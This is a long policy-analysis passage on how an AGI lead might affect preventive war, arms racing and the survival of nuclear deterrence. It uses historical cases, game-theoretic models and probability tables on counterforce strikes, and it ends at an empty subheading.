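The United States gained little from its monopoly on nuclear weapons. While it lasted, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for controlling atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. Fear of the bomb may have stopped Stalin from going further, such as by shooting down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, but nobody can show how much difference it made. A monopoly on AGI might be more useful than a few dozen bombs, because a state could use it every day to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

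#### China's bomb, 1961–64

In the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. John F. Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop it or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and an invasion by Taiwan's forces.

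A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that bombing would probably only delay it. In September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Fearon's model explains this decision better than it explains the one in the 1940s. The attack would have been easier, but the expected shift in power was small. The study was right in one respect, because China did not use its bomb to push the United States out of Asia, as some officials had feared. But American intelligence analysts expected China's first bomb to contain plutonium, and it contained enriched uranium, so air strikes might well have missed the most important plant.

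#### The strikes on Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, killing senior officers and nuclear scientists, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what a power station needs, but American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building a weapon. The case therefore fits Debs and Monteiro's account of attacks launched on suspicion.

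Iran could do relatively little in return. Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, while around 1,000 died in Iran. After the American strikes, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

The Pentagon estimated in July that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by one to two years. But Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

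A delay of a year or two might be worth more in a contest over AI than in one over nuclear weapons. If the leader's economy doubled every year, it would be four times as large by the end of a two-year delay. But trained models are easier to save than centrifuges, because engineers can copy them to another building before an attack. The lagging state would still need computing power to run them, so an attacker might have to keep destroying new data centres.

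In 2025 the attackers faced an opponent with no nuclear weapons and few ways to hurt them. A leading state would probably be most willing to attack a lagging state in the same position. It would be much more reluctant to attack China or Russia, unless it thought it could first destroy their nuclear forces.

### Attacking to prevent a monopoly

A lagging state would have to attack a stronger one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence should still expect such an attack. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China or Russia should see an American project as a threat to its survival and might well use force to stop it.

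Katzke and Futerman see only three ways such a race could avoid a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but that contradicts their assumption that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might believe it could win the race itself, but then the United States could not count on winning. They do not argue that their assumptions are true. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that other states can keep up, can reject their conclusion.

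Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a lagging state would attack. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres might stop it, but the two countries at the forefront of AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. A reader of Delaney's essay expected superintelligence to look like an ordinary commercial product, so other governments would react to it more as they did to computers than to nuclear missiles.

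But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The crisis might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the existing danger of war there.

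A lagging state might also hope to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and count on the other side also wanting to avoid a nuclear war. In the earlier example, a lagging state would attack if it expected less than 4 in damage from war. If a nuclear war would do it 15 in damage, more than the whole stake, it should still attack as long as it thought the chance of one was below about 27 per cent and expected no other damage from attacking. Nuclear weapons therefore remove the incentive only if a state thinks its attack would carry a substantial risk of nuclear war.

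### Could the threat of sabotage prevent the race?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would make such attacks unnecessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage its project, first by secretly interfering with the training of its models and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. No state would try, because every government would expect this response. Rivals would have reason to carry out the threat because the project might succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy, or its owner might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

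Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. This arrangement resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which rivals can spot a project in time to stop it.

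Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, soon published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, sums up their main objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, and then use it to block any attack.

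Delaney replies to several of these objections in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He expects the rapid improvement of AI by AI to take months or years, which would give China time to detect it, though a sudden breakthrough could catch China unprepared. He answers the objection about the lack of a threshold by comparing the situation to Russian aircraft flying near NATO countries. NATO hasn't announced exactly what would make it shoot one down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO never shot any down. He accepts that the United States could expand its computing power so gradually that no single step provoked a response, but says China could answer with small acts of sabotage that would show where its limits were.

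The objection about escalation is harder to answer. China would have good reason to fear fierce retaliation for a missile strike on American soil. Milder methods, such as cyberattacks or cutting cables, are less likely to start a war but may not cause much delay. Delaney notes that AI computing is now concentrated in relatively few places and fairly easy to damage. But the United States could respond by moving data centres underground or spreading training over many sites, and China would then have to use more force to cause the same delay. He suggests Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because Russia cannot compete in AI any other way.

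He gives a probability for each step of the argument:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three happen | about 25% |

These are his personal estimates, and small changes to them change the total a lot. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the total would be 12.5 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That is a high risk for a system meant to keep the peace, though the estimate may be too high, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight on.

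### Racing without attacking

If attacking is too dangerous, a worried state can try to develop AI faster instead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries that cannot attack each other. Each country decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by shifting resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one of them will get AGI first.

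If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of hurrying, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both are likely to accelerate, even though both might be better off if neither did. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

Katzke and Futerman believe that the second description fits superintelligence better. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the other was doing the same. They reach this view by considering more of the dangers of racing, such as war, loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power inside the winning country. Whether the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe the race is. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial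 General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly adds risks that build up over time to a series of game models. He finds that these risks, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation.

A state could also make itself less vulnerable to whatever its rival builds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on this, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. In Fearon's model, such preparations would reduce the shift in power a state has to fear. If a lagging state could hold its rival's future chance of winning a war to 55 per cent instead of 95, it would have no reason to attack. But it would need to finish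 these preparations before the rival pulled ahead, and the states that most need them may be the least able to afford them.

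## Could a leading state disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

China and Russia both have a second-strike capability, so a leading state that attacked either one could still lose its largest cities to nuclear retaliation, even if it were a hundred times richer. Katzke and Futerman therefore think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

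In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea (a counterforce strike), block the launch order, or shoot down missiles in flight. A serious attempt would probably combine all three.

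### Destroying the weapons

Nuclear states use several kinds of launcher so that no single method of attack works against all of them. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker knows where the silos are but needs an almost direct hit to destroy one. Trucks and submarines are much easier to destroy, but the attacker has to find them first.

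Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, from the magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes, and from satellite radar images of wakes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also discusses satellites with lasers, which might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones, which could follow them once found.

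A state whose submarines were being hunted could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam the attacker's sensors, or keep its submarines near home, where its own forces can protect them. It might even put them in a large lake such as Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. An attacker that missed just one submarine could face retaliation with as many as 200 warheads.

AI is probably better suited to finding trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software could be trained to recognise China's launchers from the many pictures of them on parade in Beijing. Narrowing down a truck's location would leave a much smaller area to bombard. But some countermeasures are cheap, such as nets over roads and dummy trucks. Driving faster also helps, because where there are plenty of roads, a truck that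 doubles its speed could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time a missile arrives.

In peacetime, however, most of these weapons are not hidden. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. A surprise attacker would need to find only the submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could land within ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. A state that feared such an attack could send out its launchers and submarines whenever relations worsened, or always keep more of them on patrol.

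### Stopping the order to launch

The American system for detecting an attack and passing on the president's orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is both the most likely way for AI to threaten such a system and the hardest to assess. Hackers might blind early-warning sensors or delay an order while the attacker hunted for more launchers.

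Hacking would be less useful against equipment not connected to outside networks, and bombing would not reach command bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker also could not test its methods on the real system, because the other side might notice and think a war was starting. The attacker would have to practise on a model built from whatever its spies had learned.

Even killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response if Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership was dead.

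### Shooting down the missiles

According to Pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the shots were independent, firing four at a warhead would stop it 96 per cent of the time, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. Decoys would use them up faster. Winter-Levy mentions American missile-defence plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

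AI might get better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn partly from a rival's missile tests, which the rival could stage to mislead it. AI might also make interceptors much cheaper, a possibility central to Pimpale's argument.

A state can also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Traffickers get large quantities of drugs past border guards, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

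### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose a rival has *N* warheads. The attacker destroys each one before launch with probability *k* and intercepts each survivor with probability *i*. A given warhead gets through with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *i*). If what happens to one warhead does not affect the others, the chance that none arrives is

(1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *i*))^*N*.

| Destroyed before launch (*k*) | Survivors intercepted (*i*) | Average number arriving, of 300 | Chance that none of 300 arrives | Chance that none of 600 arrives |
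|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 15 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 0% | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% | 94% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, and a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each survivor, would still have a 78 per cent chance of being hit at least once. To be 99 per cent sure of avoiding any hit with the same defences, it would have to reduce each warhead's chance of surviving the first strike to about 1 in 3,000. A smaller arsenal is much more vulnerable. If the rival had only 50 warheads, the attacker's chance of avoiding any hit would rise from 22 per cent to 78 per cent.

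These figures could be badly wrong because warheads do not succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 300 warheads are split evenly among six submarines, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. It then has about a 74 per cent chance of sinking all six and avoiding any hit, compared with 22 per cent before. But any submarine that survives can launch 50 warheads. The average number that land is still 1.5, but failures are rarer, so about six warheads land in each failed attack instead of two.

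The chance of success could also be much lower than the formula implies. A submarine that evaded the search might also fire from a direction that the attacker's defences cover poorly. If interceptors stopped only half of the surviving warheads instead of 90 per cent, the original 22 per cent chance would fall to about one in 2,000. A single software fault could also impair both the search and the defence. The attacker would have to estimate how such failures are linked without ever having tried the whole operation.

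### Why deterrence might survive

Fearon thinks this uncertainty would protect nuclear states even from a superintelligent opponent ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). He argues that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

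Fearon also thinks it is more useful to ask what superintelligence could not do than to imagine everything it could. For example, if a general chose a route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence would let an enemy predict the route without information about the toss. A state could choose routes for its mobile launchers in the same way, though an enemy might still see them once they moved.

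Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine sensor reports well enough to guarantee a disarming strike. The task is already hard on a battlefield, where an approximate answer might be enough to destroy most of an enemy's tanks. But an attacker that makes a single mistake about submarines could lose several cities. Winter-Levy agrees that the problem is very hard but is not sure it is impossible for extremely advanced AI.

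Geist also expects AI to improve deception. An attacker that had 1,500 warheads and aimed two at each target could hit 750 targets. A rival with 150 launchers could use up the attacker's entire arsenal by adding 600 convincing decoys. The attacker would then need better sensors or more warheads.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such limits on superintelligence. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn of weapons nobody has yet imagined. These possibilities are a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but they do not make any particular way of defeating it more likely. A new weapon would also have to work the first time, against an enemy that could destroy cities if it failed.

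### The argument that AI could end deterrence

Well before the recent advances in AI, some scholars thought second strikes were becoming less secure. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they stood by this view 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. They had modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's shrunken arsenal and found that it might well destroy all of Russia's long-range weapons. Pimpale thinks they made several optimistic assumptions in their model.

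In 2017 Lieber and Press argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles had made every kind of launcher more vulnerable. They estimated that an American submarine-launched missile's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent in 2017. Accurate missiles can also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale says this could reduce the deaths from a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to order one. But accuracy does not help an attacker find a submarine, and Russia has since introduced new submarines and mobile missiles.

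Pimpale argues mainly that deterrence has lasted because the equipment to defeat it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible to build. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and roads, fleets of underwater drones, and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He doesn't assume that the AI is superintelligent or that robots replace factory workers, so his scenario depends on less dramatic advances than many others.

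He supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on production and launches. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production and launch costs to fall by two thirds to four fifths.

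Pimpale argues that part of this production spending pays for engineers, and that components are often expensive because of the research behind them. For example, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost more than $100,000 but might contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This is plausible for equipment made in small numbers but less convincing for 100,000 interceptors, because the research cost would be spread over so many that eliminating it would save little on each one. Mass production would make interceptors cheaper, but a rival could mass-produce missiles too.

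His missile defence example needs an even larger saving. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, and says that defence would make economic sense if the interceptor cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, which would suit a leader with a much bigger budget but would not give it an advantage per dollar.

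Interceptors in orbit are also out of range of any given launch site most of the time. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile as it climbed, and many more for a faster missile. At $100,000 each, those 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. A fleet of 100,000 could stop about 62 such missiles launched together from one place. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but a rival that launched hundreds before the strike landed would overwhelm the fleet.

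Pimpale also assumes that the leader's costs fall while its rival's do not. This is reasonable for Russia, which has almost no AI industry, but much less so for China. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare an attack after gaining a sufficient AI lead. If China stayed about seven months behind, as it is now, it would have similar AI long before the United States was ready to attack. His scenario therefore requires a much longer lead than today's, or progress so fast that seven months makes an enormous difference.

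### How quickly could the rival respond?

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive mainly because threatened states would respond, and many of their options, such as decoys and netting, require little technology. Pimpale expects the leader to develop answers to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent new ones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position in between, describing nuclear weapons as a way to gain time, which helps only a state that can use it to improve its own AI and weapons. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, that Russia might eventually become too weak to keep up, and that smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm.

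States have sometimes been slow to counter a rival's military advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

The rival would have the most time to respond if it could see the leader's preparations. The leader could not secretly launch 100,000 interceptors or fill the oceans with drones, although it might disguise the purpose of some satellites. A sudden improvement in software would be much harder to detect. If an AI system found the rival's mobile launchers in pictures the leader already had, the rival might never know.

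But the software alone would not give the leader a missile shield. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's 300 warheads and could intercept none of the survivors, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. Building a shield would warn the rival, so a large nuclear power could lose its ability to retaliate if it failed to respond, or if the leader could build the shield within months. The leader might disarm a small nuclear power with little warning, because there would be far fewer weapons to find.

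### How much risk would a leader accept?

The other major disagreement is about how close to perfect a first strike must be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. Let *π* be the chance of success, *V* the value of the prize, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. If waiting would leave the state no worse off, it gains on average by attacking when

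*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If the attacker loses almost nothing in the strike itself, an attack with a 22 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 3.5 times the damage from retaliation. At 74 per cent, the prize has to be worth only 35 per cent of the damage, and at 97 per cent, only 3 per cent. A leader that expected to lose its advantage by waiting, as in a preventive war, would attack for an even smaller prize.

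Governments have been cautious about trying to disarm nuclear-armed rivals. Pimpale describes a secret American study in 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but the United States did not attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even a president who did would have to order a nuclear attack based on information that nobody could fully check. A failed strike could destroy the United States, while the danger of letting a rival catch up in AI would be much less certain.

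Strategists disagree about whether a strike has to be perfect. Most academic specialists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the United States would suffer so much that destroying the other nine tenths would hardly matter. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that took this view might not attack, but it might take greater risks in a crisis because it expected to suffer less than its opponent.

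AI could also change how much damage rulers are willing to accept. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the concern that once machines run a country's industry, leaders who are safe themselves might care less about protecting civilians. An authoritarian government might then take risks that an elected one would not. This is speculative, but it means that deterrence could weaken even without better missile defences.

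### Why fear of a strike is dangerous in itself

A state can react to the possibility of a disarming strike even if it is not vulnerable to one. In the earlier example, a state with 300 warheads that waited until after a first strike could expect 1.5 of them to reach the enemy. If it launched them all on warning, before the attack landed, it could expect 30 to get through the same defences. Doubling its arsenal to 600 and waiting would raise the expected number only to three. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike therefore has a strong reason to launch early, as well as to build more.

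But a warning can be false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged that the system had malfunctioned. A government that expected missiles to arrive within ten minutes would give its officers less time to make such a judgement.

Other precautions have similar drawbacks. A state could let junior commanders launch without orders from the capital, in case hackers cut off communications, but this would make an unauthorised launch more likely. It could also drive the trucks that carry its nuclear missiles faster, but they would then be more likely to crash. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states that are falling behind might be especially tempted to automate the decision to launch. Horowitz (2026) similarly finds that states appear less likely to use AI dangerously in their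 nuclear forces when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

China may already be expanding its nuclear forces to protect its second strike from American missiles and defences, even without any great breakthrough in AI. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and reported that it was working towards being able to launch on warning. China has not explained its build-up, and it may also want more influence or prestige.

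Fearon thinks a leading state is unlikely to plan a disarming strike when there is no crisis. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Even if the leading state did not intend to attack, its rival might see that its own weapons were vulnerable and consider using them before it lost them. Knowing this, the leading state would have more reason to strike.

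Pimpale doubts that arms control could prevent this, because the leader would have no reason to sign a treaty that benefited only its rival. But the leader would also benefit if a limit on its interceptors persuaded the rival not to launch on warning, since a false alarm would then be less likely to trigger an attack on the leader's cities. The limit would have to apply to something the rival could check, such as the number of interceptors in orbit, because the rival could not easily tell how well the leader's software found its launchers.

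## What would a surviving nuclear arsenal protect, and who would be left without protection?

If China or Russia could still destroy several of the leading state's cities after any attack, the leading state would have good reason not to invade. But its lead would give it many other ways to hurt them, and nuclear weapons are a poor defence against most of those. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Most of the other 184 members of the United Nations have no ally that has promised to use nuclear weapons to defend them.

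### What is worth a nuclear war?

Starting a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate would be close to suicide, so a threat to do it deliberately is hard to believe. Schelling saw that a state can instead take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody wants, such as putting its missiles on alert. Each side then has to decide how much of that risk it will accept before backing down.

Let *v* be how much worse backing down would be for a state than getting its way, and *D* how much worse a nuclear war would be than getting its way. If standing firm would lead either to war or to the state getting its way, the state should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below *v*/*D*.

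Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 100 for both sides, and that a lagging state values its independence at 80, a distant ally at 10 and avoiding a bad trade deal at 1. It should then run a risk of up to 80 per cent to stay independent, 10 per cent to save the ally and 1 per cent to avoid the trade deal. If conquering the lagging state is worth only 20 to the leader, the leader should back down once the risk passes 20 per cent, long before the lagging state should.

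In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear states are decided more by a "balance of nerves" than by a balance of power. He points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over issues that matter enough to it. That limits what the United States can demand, however rich it becomes.

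The limit is much weaker for smaller demands. No government would run a serious risk of nuclear war over a tariff, a stolen design or a foreign campaign to influence an election. A leading state could also divide a large demand into small ones. If it imposed 25 losses of 3 on its rival, one at a time, the rival should accept no more than a 3 per cent risk of war to prevent any one of them, although together they would be nearly as bad as losing its independence. To avoid this, the rival would have to choose a point at which it would resist and convince the leading state that it would do so.

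### Smaller wars between nuclear states

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a stable nuclear balance might make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight a limited war with less fear that it will escalate. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. The effect is strongest when nuclear war is very unlikely, because any real chance that a border clash could turn nuclear should also discourage the clash.

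Nuclear arsenals have not prevented war between India and Pakistan, though they may have helped to keep it short. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The next year Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, and India fought to drive them out but kept its army on its own side of the Line of Control. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets well inside Pakistan, including air bases, and the fighting stopped after four days.

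Evidence for the paradox across many states is weaker. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether states made more threats, challenged more borders or escalated more territorial conflicts after they acquired nuclear weapons. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of their book, reports that they found little sign of this. They accept that Russia's actions in Ukraine may be an exception.

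Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, apply similar reasoning to AI in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They argue that whether AGI undermines nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, but it could fight proxy wars almost at will, because nuclear powers generally don't use their nuclear weapons in such wars and the side with better conventional forces can expect to win. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect nuclear states to take extreme risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead.

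The division between defending the homeland and policing the globe leaves out a good deal. A leader with the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could damage a rival's power grid or banks without invading, and it is unclear at what point the rival would treat this as an attack on its survival. Nuclear threats can also affect wars fought outside a nuclear power's homeland. Russia has made repeated nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and these probably made Western governments slower to supply long-range weapons.

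Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a weak nuclear state could get round missile defences by threatening to explode a hidden stockpile at home and bring on a nuclear winter. The threat would probably work less well than they imply. In most models, nuclear winter depends on soot from burning cities, and an explosion in a remote desert would burn little. Carrying out the threat would also be national suicide, so it would be believable only if the state were about to be destroyed anyway.

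### Do nuclear weapons help a state make demands?

A leading state would probably have nuclear weapons too, and might hope to use them to extract concessions. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used Sechser's data on 210 compellent threats to test whether this works, counting each threatening state and each target separately. They called a threat successful only if the target met all the demands and the threatening state did not have to use force. This is stricter than requiring full compliance alone, so the success rates are lower than those in Sechser's earlier study.

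| Comparison | Nuclear-armed states | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (states without nuclear weapons) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Estimated success rate with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (states without nuclear weapons) |
| Threats backed by a show of force | 78% | 74% (states without nuclear weapons) |

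The study shows no sign that nuclear weapons help threats succeed, but the gap in the third row is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that they make threats fail. Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, in seven crises, and in most of those nobody hinted at a nuclear attack. The book also examines 348 territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995. Perkovich reports that nuclear-armed states won concessions in 35 per cent of their disputes and other states in 36 per cent.

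Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute these results to the limits of nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb cannot capture a city intact or free a hostage, and it would not have helped the United States find Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001. Using one would also provoke outrage and perhaps sanctions, which a state making a demand rarely has enough at stake to accept. These reasons apply much less to AI. Drones and cyberattacks can do limited damage to chosen targets, so a leading state's threats to use them would be easier to believe.

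#### Kroenig's contrary finding

By contrast, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that in crises between nuclear states, the one with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In his theory, the superior state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will run a greater risk of one. In the earlier formula, superiority reduces *D*. If the leading state's *D* fell from 100 to 20, it should be willing to run a 50 per cent risk over a stake worth 10, instead of a 10 per cent risk. If Kroenig is right, missile defences could help a leading state win disputes even if they let through too many warheads to make a first strike safe.

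The two studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Kroenig asked whether the better-armed of two nuclear states tends to win, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear states make more successful threats than other states. CNAS (2014), an American think tank, points out that both could be right. Nuclear threats may usually be too hard to believe to work, but superiority may still matter in the few crises with a real danger of nuclear war.

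They also define success differently. Kroenig relied mainly on a database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of its cases contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union protested. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, while Sechser's data count it as a failed threat, because Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an army drove it out.

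In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) replied that the problem was Sechser's data. Hardly anything in them predicts whether a threat will succeed, and some versions of the analysis suggest that weak states are better at coercion than strong ones. He thought this so implausible that scholars should not use the data. But weak states may choose more carefully when to make threats.

Kroenig's result is fragile. His 52 observations are 26 pairs of opponents, counted once from each side. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found a coding error that had made the result look more certain than it was. After they corrected it and adjusted for the small number of cases, there was about a 7 per cent chance of seeing a pattern this strong if superiority had no effect. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. Having a secure second strike predicted victory more reliably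 than having more weapons did, though Higgins and his colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises. If that result holds up, it suggests that lagging nuclear states would not need to match the leader's arsenal.

#### The crises that never happened

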